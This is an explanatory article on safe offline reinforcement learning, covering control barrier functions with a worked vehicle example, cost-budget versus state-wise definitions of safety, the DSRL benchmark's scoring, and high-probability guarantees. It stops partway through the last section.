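# Definitions of safe offline reinforcement learning and learned safety certificates

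## Learning from fixed data, and what a barrier function does

Safe offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a controller from recorded experience alone, and the controller must respect safety constraints once it runs on the real system. The controller might steer a car or choose a patient's treatment. Trial and error would be dangerous in both cases, but driving logs and treatment histories already exist.

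The field combines two older ones: reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act from rewards, and control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Safety certificates come from control theory. A safety certificate is a function whose proven properties imply that the system stays out of danger, and the most important one here is the control barrier function. Researchers disagree about what "safe" and "offline" should mean, partly because the words have different meanings in the two older fields.

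### Decision processes and recorded data

A reinforcement learning task is modeled as a Markov decision process, which the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) writes as a tuple (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S is the set of states the system can be in, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the system moves to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. d₀ is the probability distribution of the starting state, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

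A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted reward,

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation runs over the trajectories that π itself produces. Safety enters as a second signal, a cost c(s, a), and researchers most often put a cost budget on it, an upper limit on the expected total per episode.

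In the offline problem, the algorithm receives a dataset of transitions that stays fixed during learning. Each transition holds a state, an action, the next state, a reward and (in the safe version) a cost. The behaviour policy, written π_β, is whatever chose the recorded actions. In hospital data, that would be the physicians. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark assembled from more than 75,000 simulated trajectories on 38 tasks. Its behaviour policy is a mixture, because the researchers trained several controllers per task under different cost limits and pooled the results. The learning algorithm usually has no access to π_β itself, only to the recorded transitions.

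Online, off-policy and offline learning differ in where the data comes from and when it is collected. In the simplest online method, the current policy acts, the algorithm uses the resulting data to update it, and the updated policy acts next. An off-policy method also learns from actions that other policies chose. It typically keeps the experience of all earlier versions of the policy in a replay buffer, and the current policy continues to add to it. In offline learning, data collection ends before learning begins, and the policy first acts after training is over.

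"Off-policy" describes whose actions the data contain, and "offline" describes whether more data can arrive. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, treats offline learning as the extreme case of off-policy learning. *The Least Restriction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies ordinary off-policy algorithms as "online" because they alternate between improving a policy and collecting data with it. As Levine and colleagues point out, a standard off-policy algorithm can be made offline by filling its buffer with the fixed dataset and setting the number of new steps per round to zero, but the result will often perform poorly.

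### Why unrecorded actions look too good

The trouble starts with the value function. Q(s, a) stands for the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, trains a neural network to match the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

with the maximum over all actions a′ available in the next state. Nothing restricts that maximum to actions in the dataset. For an action that nobody took near s′, the network returns a number anyway, an extrapolation from whatever it did see.

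Suppose five actions are available in s′ and each is truly worth 10. The dataset covers two of them, which the network estimates at 10.1 and 9.8. It estimates the other three at 7, 11 and 16, so the maximum is 16. The maximum would still be 16 if the estimate of 7 were 2, so low errors do not offset high ones. Errors that are too low as often as too high therefore bias the target for s upwards, and the inflated target then feeds into the targets for the states that lead to s. An online learner would soon try the action estimated at 16, receive about 10, and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action.

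*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this extrapolation error and argued that no practical dataset will cover every state-action pair. The error had a large effect on the algorithms of the time. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) ran existing off-policy and offline methods on several Atari games, with data from a single behaviour policy in each. They scored below not only an online learner but also the behaviour policy that had produced their data, so simply imitating that policy would have been a reasonable alternative. The methods with stable value estimates did best.

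Similarly, an algorithm that minimises estimated cost will favour actions whose danger it underestimates. A careful behaviour policy makes this worse because it leaves few records of dangerous actions. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for learning barrier functions from fixed datasets, lists missing or rare unsafe transitions among the main weaknesses of existing safe offline methods.

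States can be unfamiliar as well as actions. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a seemingly easy case, in which every recorded state comes with the correct action and the algorithm only has to copy it. If the learned policy errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps still grows as H²ε (plus a constant). This is because one mistake can carry the system into a state unlike any in the data, where the error rate ε no longer applies and the policy may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the learner can instead gather states by running its own policy and get the correct actions for them, the bound grows as Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, H²ε is ten mistakes per episode, while Hε is one mistake every ten episodes. These are worst-case figures, and a system in which the policy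 can easily recover from mistakes will do better.

States and actions that the fixed dataset does not cover are called out-of-distribution, and the mismatch between the data and what the new policy encounters is called distributional shift. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the two usual remedies: keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy π_β, or learning deliberately low value estimates. Staying close to π_β limits how much the learned policy can improve on it, and low estimates steer the policy away from unrecorded actions that would have been fine.

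### Failure sets and forward invariance

Control theorists instead ask first which states the system can be kept in, and then which actions keep it there. They write x for the state and u for the action, both of which change continuously in time. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) connects this notation to that of reinforcement learning by sampling, so that s and a are the values of x and u at each time step.

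The standard model is

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x′ is now the rate of change of x and no longer the next state. The term f(x) is the drift, what the system does when the input is zero, and g(x) describes how the input pushes it. The input must come from a set U of allowed values, since real brakes and motors have limits.

The failure set F contains the states that count as violations, such as positions inside an obstacle. The next step is to find a set of states C that does not overlap F and is forward invariant, meaning that the system never leaves C once inside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to C if C is forward invariant. Because this definition involves no averaging, a single exit from C violates it.

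A function B describes the set C as C = {x : B(x) ≥ 0}. B is positive inside C, zero on its boundary and negative outside. (Signs vary between papers; in Kushwaha and Biron's notation, the function is zero or less on the safe set.) In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo showed that a system without inputs stays inside such a set exactly when B is not decreasing at any point of the boundary as the system moves. The proof needs the slope of B to be non-zero there, so that the boundary is a proper edge.

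Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, which gives a controller no warning before it arrives. Earlier attempts to extend it demanded that B never decrease anywhere in C. That works but forbids far too much, since a car could then never use up any of its distance to an obstacle. The modern condition lets B fall, at a rate that shrinks as B does. B is a control barrier function if, at every state in C, some allowed u satisfies

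L_f B(x) + L_g B(x) u + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

L_f B is the slope of B multiplied by f, which is the rate at which B would change under drift alone. L_g B is the slope of B multiplied by g, which is the effect of each unit of input on that rate. Both are called Lie derivatives. The sum L_f B + L_g B u is the rate of change of B under the input u. The condition lets B decrease no faster than κ(B), where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Far inside C, B may therefore decrease quickly. On the boundary, where B = 0, it may not decrease at all, which is Nagumo's condition.

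With κ(B) = 0.5B, for instance, B can fall no faster than B(0)e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero. If the condition also holds in a region outside C, where B and κ(B) are negative, it forces B to rise there, so a system that noise has pushed out of C moves back towards it. The resulting theorem, set out by Ames and colleagues, is that a controller keeps C forward invariant if it always picks an input satisfying the inequality and its output changes at a bounded rate as the state changes. Conversely, if C is closed and bounded and some mild assumptions hold, B meets the condition in C whenever any controller can keep the system there, so requiring the condition excludes no such set that could be made safe.

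### The filter

The condition says which inputs are safe and leaves open which to use. Usually a reference controller π_ref already exists, perhaps one that a reinforcement learning algorithm trained for the task with no thought of safety. The safety filter takes its proposal and solves

minimise ‖u − π_ref(x)‖² over u in U, subject to L_f B(x) + L_g B(x) u + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The state x is known at any given moment, so L_f B, L_g B and κ(B) are numbers and the constraint is linear in u. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The filter passes the proposed input unchanged if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise returns the nearest input that does. The problem simplifies greatly when u is a single number, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* notes for one such system. In the example that follows,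 the filter amounts to a speed limit.

### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle stands at distance d metres from a wall and approaches it at a speed u that it can set directly. It must not come closer than 1 metre, so the failure set is d < 1 and the obvious choice is B = d − 1. The distance changes at rate −u, which makes f = 0 and g = −1, and hence L_f B = 0 and L_g B = −1. With κ(B) = 0.5B the condition reads

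−u + 0.5(d − 1) ≥ 0, or u ≤ 0.5(d − 1).

At d = 3 the limit is 1 metre per second. If the reference controller outputs 2, the filter lowers it to 1. An output of 0.8 passes through unchanged. At d = 2 the limit is 0.5, and at d = 1 it is zero. A vehicle that always drives at the limit keeps getting closer to the 1-metre line but never crosses it.

The choice of κ determines how early the filter intervenes. With κ(B) = 2B, the limit at d = 3 would be 4, and the filter would allow the requested speed of 2 until d = 2. Both versions are safe in continuous time. But a computer acts in steps, and a filter that recomputed only every three seconds would hold the speed of 1 from d = 3 all the way into the wall. In practice the steps are short. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) report in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that controllers of this type had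 run on a walking robot and on scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

Real vehicles cannot set their speed directly, so let the input u now be acceleration, with braking limited to 2 metres per second squared. The state is the pair (d, v), where v is the speed towards the wall. The rate of change of B = d − 1 is now −v, which does not depend on u, so L_g B = 0 everywhere. At d = 3 and v = 4 the condition becomes −4 + 1 ≥ 0, which is false whatever the driver does. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) concludes more generally that a function with L_g B = 0 everywhere is not a control barrier function unless every controller is safe.

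One fix is to limit the speed as well as the position, which brings the input back into the inequality. The old speed limit, v ≤ 0.5(d − 1), can serve as the new safe set. To stay on the edge of this set, the vehicle must slow down at a rate of 0.5v. The brakes can supply the 1.5 m/s² this requires at 3 m/s, but not the 3 m/s² it requires at 6 m/s. Ames and colleagues warned in the 2016 paper that their construction for such cases may fail when inputs have limits.

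What works is to put the braking distance into the certificate. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At speed 4 with a = 2 that is 4 metres, and with the 1-metre margin the vehicle needs d ≥ 5. The certificate becomes

B = d − 1 − v²/4.

The rate of change of B is −v − (v/2)u. Under full braking, u = −2, the two terms cancel and B stays constant, so at least one allowed input always satisfies the condition as long as B starts at zero or above and the vehicle is moving towards the wall. With κ(B) = 0.5B again and v = 4, the filter forbids any acceleration at d = 13, requires braking of at least 1.5 at d = 7, and requires the full 2 at d = 5.

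At d = 4 and v = 4, the vehicle is 3 metres clear of the failure set, so B = d − 1 gives 3. But the vehicle cannot avoid failure, because even with the brakes fully on it crosses the 1-metre line at 2 metres per second. The new B gives −1 at this state. A certificate has to describe what can still happen from a state as well as where the system is. The new B does this exactly for a vehicle moving towards the wall, because its safe set is the viable set, the largest set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever.

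The braking formula is a special case of a general recipe in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues. The recipe starts with an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. For each state, it takes the smallest safety margin that occurs while following the manoeuvre from that state. Under mild conditions, this smallest margin is a control barrier function, and the manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier function's inequality. For the vehicle, the margin is d − 1 and the manoeuvre is full braking. The margin is smallest at standstill, which gives the barrier function d − 1 − v²/4. A poorly chosen manoeuvre still gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller safe set than necessary.

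Simulations in the 2016 paper show the practical difference. A car with a desired speed of 22 metres per second comes up behind a slower one and must keep a gap of 1.8 seconds. The first certificate, the gap minus 1.8 times the speed, includes the speed, so the input appears in its condition. It kept the required gap, but only by requiring acceleration and braking beyond the paper's comfort limits. The paper then derives a second certificate from the stopping times of both cars, with braking capped at a quarter of gravity. With this certificate, the car began to brake earlier and stayed within both limits. The derivation took an appendix of separate cases for two cars on a straight road, and the paper leaves the general problem open. The difficulty of deriving certificates by hand is much of the reason for learning B from data.

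### Two senses of "online"

In reinforcement learning, "online" and "offline" describe where the training data come from. An online method learns from new interaction with the system, while an offline method learns from a fixed dataset. Engineers also use the words to describe when a calculation runs, either while the machine operates (online) or beforehand (offline). The 2019 overview of barrier functions uses "offline" in this second sense when it describes an optimisation that designs a robot's gait. That computation is finished before the robot walks and involves no fixed dataset.

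A barrier filter can be trained offline and still require computation while the system runs. Tayal and colleagues train B on recorded transitions, without new interaction or a model of the dynamics. When the system runs, however, their filter solves a quadratic program at every step, which requires f and g at the current state to compute L_f B and L_g B. Similarly, Levine and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods that learn a model of the dynamics and then use it to plan actions at test time.

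Online learning uses data from new interaction to change a policy, a certificate or a model. Run-time computation is calculation during operation, and it need not change any learned parameter. The vehicle's filter performs run-time computation each time it calculates a new speed limit, but it learns nothing from the drive. If it also re-estimated the braking limit on a wet road from the last few stops, and adjusted B to match, it would be learning online as well.

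## Safety as a cost budget or as no violation in any state

The most common definition of safety in offline reinforcement learning is a limit on average cost. It comes from the constrained Markov decision process, an ordinary decision process with two additions: a cost c(s, a) that is never negative, and a cost budget κ. (This κ is a number and has no connection with the function κ(B) in the barrier condition.) Each trajectory τ has a total reward R(τ) and a total cost C(τ), and the learner must

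maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where both expectations run over the trajectories of the learned policy. Offline methods usually also require D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε, where D measures how far the policy's choice of actions strays from that of the behaviour policy and ε is a tolerance.

The main rival definition is state-wise safety, which requires zero cost at every step of every trajectory.

Designers decide what counts as cost. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses running tasks in which a simulated robot incurs a cost whenever it crosses one of two boundary lines or exceeds a speed limit. Some papers discount costs, multiplying a cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for about 5% as much as one at the start, although it may do just as much damage.

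### Learning to stay within a budget

The standard way to handle the constraint is to penalise cost. The learner maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ), where κ is the budget and λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the policy's cost is above κ and falls when it is below. An online learner can measure the cost by running the policy. An offline learner has to estimate it from data that other policies produced, and Liu and colleagues point out that errors do more harm here than in the reward. Adding 3 to the estimated reward of every policy does not change which policy is best, but the learner compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget. If the budget is 10 and a policy with a true cost of 12 is estimated to cost 9, λ falls and the learner incurs even more cost.

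Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), a 2022 method, is deliberately cautious. According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025), it treats out-of-distribution actions as inherently risky and updates its reward values using only safe transitions. An unrecorded action with an inflated reward value, like the one estimated at 16 in the previous section's example, would therefore be treated as risky and excluded from the training targets.

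COptiDICE, also from 2022, weights each recorded state-action pair by how often the new policy would visit it relative to the behaviour policy. With the right weights, the weighted average of the recorded costs is the new policy's average cost per step. Suppose half the recorded steps are on a fast road with cost 1 and half are on a slow road with cost 0. A policy that takes the fast road a fifth as often has weights of 0.2 and 1.8, so its average cost per step is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. COptiDICE looks for the weights that give the most reward within the cost budget, and then for a policy that produces those weights. The weights must be consistent with the dynamics, because a policy has to reach a road before it can take it. Reweighting also cannot add states that are missing from the dataset.

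The constrained decision transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues does not use a multiplier. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to imitate recorded actions given what happened afterwards. At each step of a recorded trajectory, the network's input includes the total reward and total cost collected from that step onward. The network thereby learns which actions tend to precede, for instance, 80 more units of reward and 10 more units of cost. In operation, the user sets targets for these two totals, and the program subtracts the observed reward and cost from them after each step. If 10 units of the cost budget remained and the step used 1, the next input contains a cost target of 9.

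The remaining budget is updated at run time, without changing any learned parameter. This lets the user choose a new budget without retraining, but it requires a sensor that reports costs during operation. The network receives the remaining budget only as an input, and no separate check stops an action that exceeds it. Once total costs exceed the original budget, the remaining budget becomes negative, a value that no training sequence contains.

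A second difficulty is that a user may ask for more reward than is possible at the requested cost, and the network might then miss either target. The paper therefore adds artificial training examples, each of which labels a recorded trajectory with an impossible pair of targets. The trajectory chosen is the one with the highest reward among those within the cost target, so the network learns to miss the reward target rather than the cost target. On five robot tasks with a budget of 10, the average cost was 72% of the budget with the added examples and 154% without them. The policy's randomness also mattered, since a deterministic version averaged 455%, largely because of one task where its cost was more than 17 times the budget.

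Chemingui and colleagues keep the multiplier but avoid having to estimate the policy's cost. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy to make E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ) as large as possible and the other chooses λ to make it as small as possible. For any given λ, the first player faces an ordinary offline learning problem with the reward

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ).

The term (1 − γ)κ is a per-step allowance, and its discounted sum over an endless episode is exactly κ. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 5, the allowance is 0.05. At λ = 2, a step with reward 1 and cost 1 gets a new reward of −0.9, while a step with reward 1 and no cost gets 1.1. The program rewrites the rewards in the fixed dataset this way and passes the result to any existing offline method.

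Choosing λ from a continuous range would still require a cost estimate in every round. The paper instead uses a few fixed values (five between 0 and 5 in the main experiments) and a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's outcome is visible. The bandit increases the probability of choosing values of λ at which the policy scores badly. "Online" in the paper's title refers to this series of choices, and the method never collects new data.

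The paper proves that the average of the policies over all rounds approaches a solution of the game, up to an error that depends on the offline method, the number of rounds and the spacing of the λ values. The version in the experiments returns the last policy instead of the average, so the proof does not strictly cover it. The solution may be a mixture of policies whose average cost meets the budget. For example, a mixture that has a cost of 0 nine times out of ten and 50 the tenth time satisfies a budget of 5, because its average cost is 5.

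### The DSRL benchmark and its pass mark

Researchers mostly compare these methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Of its 38 tasks, 21 come from the simulator Safety Gymnasium, where robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet Safety Gym, which has shorter episodes, and nine are driving tasks in the simulator MetaDrive.

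The researchers pooled trajectories from many controllers, plotted each one by its total cost and total reward, and thinned out the crowded regions, so each dataset ranges from cautious to reckless behaviour. That range matters because trajectories with high reward and high cost can lead a learner to take risks. When they removed the best of the low-cost trajectories, the learned policies in the Bullet tasks usually had higher costs and higher rewards.

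The benchmark scores safety by the normalised cost

(C_π + ε) / (κ + ε),

where C_π is the average total cost of the policy in evaluation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when κ = 0. A policy passes if its normalised cost is at most 1. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Each published score is an average over the three budgets, three training runs with different random seeds, and 20 evaluation episodes.

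The table gives the average normalised reward and then the average normalised cost for five methods in the benchmark paper. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return observed for a task and 1 to the highest.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all trajectories | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Imitation of trajectories within budget | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
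| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

Imitating the trajectories that stayed within budget was the only one of these approaches whose normalized cost averaged below 1 in all three simulators. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the budget on one button-pressing task and almost zero in MetaDrive, where its reward was below the lowest observed return. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in estimating costs offline, since underestimates make the policy unsafe and overestimates make it overly cautious.

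Averaging over budgets also makes the test more lenient than it appears. Imitation of all trajectories ignores the budget, so its cost is roughly the same under every budget. A policy with a constant cost of 30 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against budgets of 20, 40 and 80. It would pass with an average of 0.875, even though it exceeds the budget of 20 by 50%.

Averaging over training runs has a similar effect. With a single budget of 5, the method of Chemingui and colleagues was the only one of nine whose average cost was within the budget on all eight Bullet tasks. On one of them, a drone flying between two boundaries, its average cost was 0.68 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Three non-negative numbers with that mean and standard deviation must include two near 0 and one near 2, so one of the three trained policies must have had a cost of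 about twice the budget.

The benchmark paper's first criterion is safety compliance, meaning that the agent "must not violate any safety constraints". This is consistent with the scoring if a constraint is a budget, but a reader who takes it to mean that the robot never hits anything will misread the tables.

### No violation in any state

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the state-wise definition in the form that recent offline methods use. A function h(s) is zero or less if the state s is acceptable and positive if it is a violation. They construct it from the recorded costs, with h = −1 where the cost is zero and h = 25 where it is positive. The worst value along the best possible future is

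V_h(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t), starting from s₀ = s.

A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0, which means some policy starting from that state can avoid violations forever. The feasible states together form the viable set of the previous section. The vehicle that was 4 metres from the wall and could no longer stop in time has h = −1 but V_h = 25.

The learning problem now has two parts. In feasible states, the policy should maximise reward subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, where V_h^π is the worst value of h under the policy π itself. In infeasible states, where some violation is unavoidable, it should ignore reward and minimise the future violation. In both parts, the policy must still stay close to the behaviour policy.

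Advocates of allowing no violation in any state first argue that a single violation can have severe consequences in driving or industrial control. Keswani and colleagues note that a limit on expected total cost bounds violations only in aggregate, not in each individual state.

Their other arguments concern learning. Under a budget, whether an action fits the budget depends on what the policy will do later, and the policy is still changing, so the cost estimate, the multiplier and the policy each keep shifting in response to the others. The viable set depends only on the system and its constraints, so a learner can estimate it once and then pursue reward inside it. In the method of Keswani and colleagues, each recorded transition trains the policy either towards more reward or towards less danger, so nobody has to choose how to weight one against the other.

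The two definitions are mathematically equivalent when κ = 0. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if almost every trajectory costs zero. A budget method could therefore target state-wise safety by setting its budget to zero. But no policy can then cost strictly less than the budget, which the multiplier argument usually requires. Estimation errors also matter more, since a learned cost estimate of 0.3 could come from either a safe policy or one that occasionally crashes. Chemingui and colleagues observe that most offline methods have trouble with small budgets.

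### Two policies with a budget of 10

For example, two policies might each run for 100 episodes with a cost budget of 10. Policy A incurs a cost of 10 in every episode. Policy B incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 900 in the other, so its average cost is 9.

Policy A commits minor violations in every episode, and policy B has a single disastrous episode. Both meet the budget, with normalised costs of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, which makes B look slightly safer. Both fail the state-wise test because it allows no violations. Neither test can therefore distinguish a policy with constant minor violations from one with a rare disaster.

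A short evaluation favours policy B even more. If each episode has a 1% chance of being the bad one, a test of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no bad episode and measuring a cost of zero. If it contains one, the measured average is 45, or 4.5 times the budget.

A third rule would require every episode to cost at most 10. Policy A would pass and policy B would fail. This rule limits total cost, as the budget does, but allows no exceptions, like the state-wise test.

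### When the limit really is a total

One argument for a cost budget is that many limits apply to totals. A battery wears a little with every charge, a factory may emit a certain amount per year, and a radiation worker may receive a certain dose. No single charge, emission or hour of exposure is a violation. A state-wise rule against any wear would forbid using the battery.

The reply is right about totals, but it supports the expected-cost budget only in some of these cases. If 100 trucks share an emissions cap of 1,000, the average is the right quantity because emissions add up in the atmosphere, and it makes no difference if one truck emits 900 and the others nothing. Radiation doses do not average out across people. If one worker in 100 receives 900 and the rest receive none, the average is 9 but that worker has still received 900, so the appropriate rule is the per-episode limit, which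 policy B fails.

Defenders of a cost budget can also point to chance. Suppose that at every step a drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being blown into a wall, whatever it does. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10% over 1,000 steps, and it is certain to happen over an unlimited future. Under the strict definition, no state is then feasible, so the policy should minimise violations everywhere and never pursue reward. A careful drone can still meet a budget that a careless one exceeds. But a positive budget can be unattainable too. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) tests a small grid world in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, and when this happens too often, no policy meets the budget.

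Requiring no violation in any state can still be reasonable when disturbances are random, provided their size has a known limit. If gusts never exceed a certain strength, the drone can stay far enough from the wall that even the strongest gust won't push it into the wall. The disagreement between this definition and a cost budget is then partly about how large the disturbances can be, and a fixed dataset may contain too few rare gusts to settle it.

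### Safe sets that depend on the remaining budget

Brahmanage and Kumar adapt the viable set to cost budgets. Let V_C(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q_C(s, a) be the same quantity when the first action must be a. If the remaining budget is δ, the safe states are those with V_C(s) ≤ δ and the safe actions are those with Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ. Every safe state has at least one safe action, the one with the lowest Q_C. In a system without randomness, the safe states for δ = 0 are the viable set.

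The policy takes the pair (s, δ) as input and may choose only safe actions. Without randomness, it is enough to subtract each cost from the budget and, if costs are discounted, divide the result by γ. For example, if costs are undiscounted and a robot with a budget of 10 incurs a cost of 7, it has 3 left and may no longer take any action from which the rest of the episode must cost more than 3.

When outcomes are random, this exact accounting can leave the robot with no safe action. Suppose an action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to a good state, where the lowest future cost is 0, or a bad state, where it is 20. The expected cost is 10, so a budget of 10 permits the action. But in the bad state, the robot still has a budget of only 10 and will incur a cost of at least 20, whatever it does.

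The paper replaces the exact budget with

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ.

In the example (with γ = 1), the new budget is 20 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. The average is still 10, and the robot always has a safe action. The formula takes the exact remaining budget and adds the amount by which the new state turned out worse than expected.

If some policy can meet the original budget and V_C and Q_C are exact, a policy restricted in this way provably always has a safe action and keeps its expected total cost within that budget. The budget guarantee holds only in expectation. In the example, half of all episodes cost 20 against a budget of 10, which still satisfies the theorem. The restriction may also exclude some policies that would have met the budget.

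The method first estimates V_C and Q_C from the recorded costs, ignoring reward. It then attaches a random budget of at least Q_C(s, a) to each recorded transition, computes the next budget from the formula, and runs a standard offline algorithm on the resulting data. Every recorded transition remains usable because some budget is large enough for it. Like CDT, the resulting policy handles different budgets without retraining and has to track a budget while it runs.

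On DSRL, the new method's average normalised cost was 0.57 in Safety Gymnasium, 0.67 in Bullet Safety Gym and 0.81 in MetaDrive. CDT had higher costs in the first two simulators but also earned more reward there (0.54 against 0.38 in Safety Gymnasium). Some of the new method's averages were below the limit of 1 even though individual results far exceeded it. On one button-pressing task, its average cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well above 1.

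The paper also applies the method to recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where the policy must navigate without coming too close to other vessels. The recorded ships had a close-quarters rate of 0.30. The new method had a rate of 0.26 and completed 88% of its voyages. A comparison method had the lowest rate, 0.11, but completed no voyages, and its average speed was 21 metres per second, compared with 4.4 for the recorded ships.

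### Cost first, reward second

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts cost before reward in a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. The method first trains a policy to minimise expected cost while staying close to the behaviour policy. It then trains the same network further to maximise reward, subject to expected cost being at most κ.

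The second phase weakens the ordering by letting the policy accept up to κ of cost in exchange for reward, whereas a strict ordering would allow no increase in cost for any amount of reward. Safety therefore still means staying within a cost budget, and policy B from the earlier example would count as safe. The second phase also uses a multiplier to keep the policy from losing what it learned in the first, and updates this multiplier with a cost computed from random batches of the dataset. Those batches reflect the controllers that produced the data, so the cost estimate is reliable only if the new policy stays close to those controllers.

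The ordering matters more when there are several kinds of cost. In the paper's driving example, avoiding collisions comes first, obeying traffic rules second, and comfort or fuel efficiency last. Each cost has its own budget, and each phase of training chooses only among policies that meet the earlier budgets. A designer could in principle impose a state-wise requirement on collisions by setting their budget to zero, while keeping nonzero budgets for the other costs. The difficulties of a zero budget would still apply to the collision phase.

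Yang and colleagues also bound how far the policy from the first phase can exceed its budget. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded transitions, so halving it takes four times as much data. The bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, so doubling that number makes the bound four times as large. The proof assumes that the learned policy visits no state-action pair more than a fixed multiple as often as the behaviour policy did. No such multiple exists if the learned policy visits even one pair that the behaviour policy never visited. The bound applies to the policy before reward training begins, which is not the policy a user would run.

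### State-wise aims and average scores

Papers that define safety state by state often still report results against the benchmark's cost limits. Keswani and colleagues build their method around the viable set, then report that it meets the specified cost limits on every DSRL task they evaluated. A policy that commits a few violations per episode could also meet those limits, but it would not be safe under the definition the paper starts from.

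The convention is practical because DSRL provides common data and published scores for older methods. If a paper reported only the share of episodes without violations, its results would be hard to compare with those scores. But average cost is a poor measure of whether a method achieves what it was designed for.

The exception is an average cost of zero, which requires every evaluated episode to have zero cost. In the tables of Chemingui and colleagues, which use a budget of 5 and 60 episodes per task, an entry of 0.00 after rounding means that the total cost over all 60 episodes was at most 1. FISOR, a state-wise method that a later section explains, scores 0.00 on three of the eight tasks and exceeds the budget on two. The method that Chemingui and colleagues propose, which aims only to meet the budget, scores 0.00 on two tasks. FISOR's entry of 0.17 for a drone flying in a circle could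 come from one bad episode or from small violations in most episodes.

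## Safety as a bound that holds with high probability

A cost budget and a state-wise rule both describe what a policy does once it runs. Learning from a fixed dataset adds a separate risk, because an unlucky sample can make a dangerous policy look good. Under the third definition of safety, which limits this risk, a method is safe if its policy meets a stated standard with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset it receives. (This δ is a probability, unrelated to the remaining budget δ of the previous section.) With δ = 0.05, if 1,000 teams each collected a dataset in the same way and ran the method on it, at most about 50 should end up with a policy that fails the standard.

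The standard can be a cost budget. In that case, a larger dataset would increase our confidence that policy B from the previous section meets its budget, but the policy would still have one disastrous episode in 100.

### Guarantees about the algorithm

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below a limit ρ₋ is at most δ. The user chooses ρ₋ and δ, and performance means expected discounted reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. An algorithm that never returned a policy would be safe by this definition but useless, so it matters how much data an algorithm needs before it returns one.

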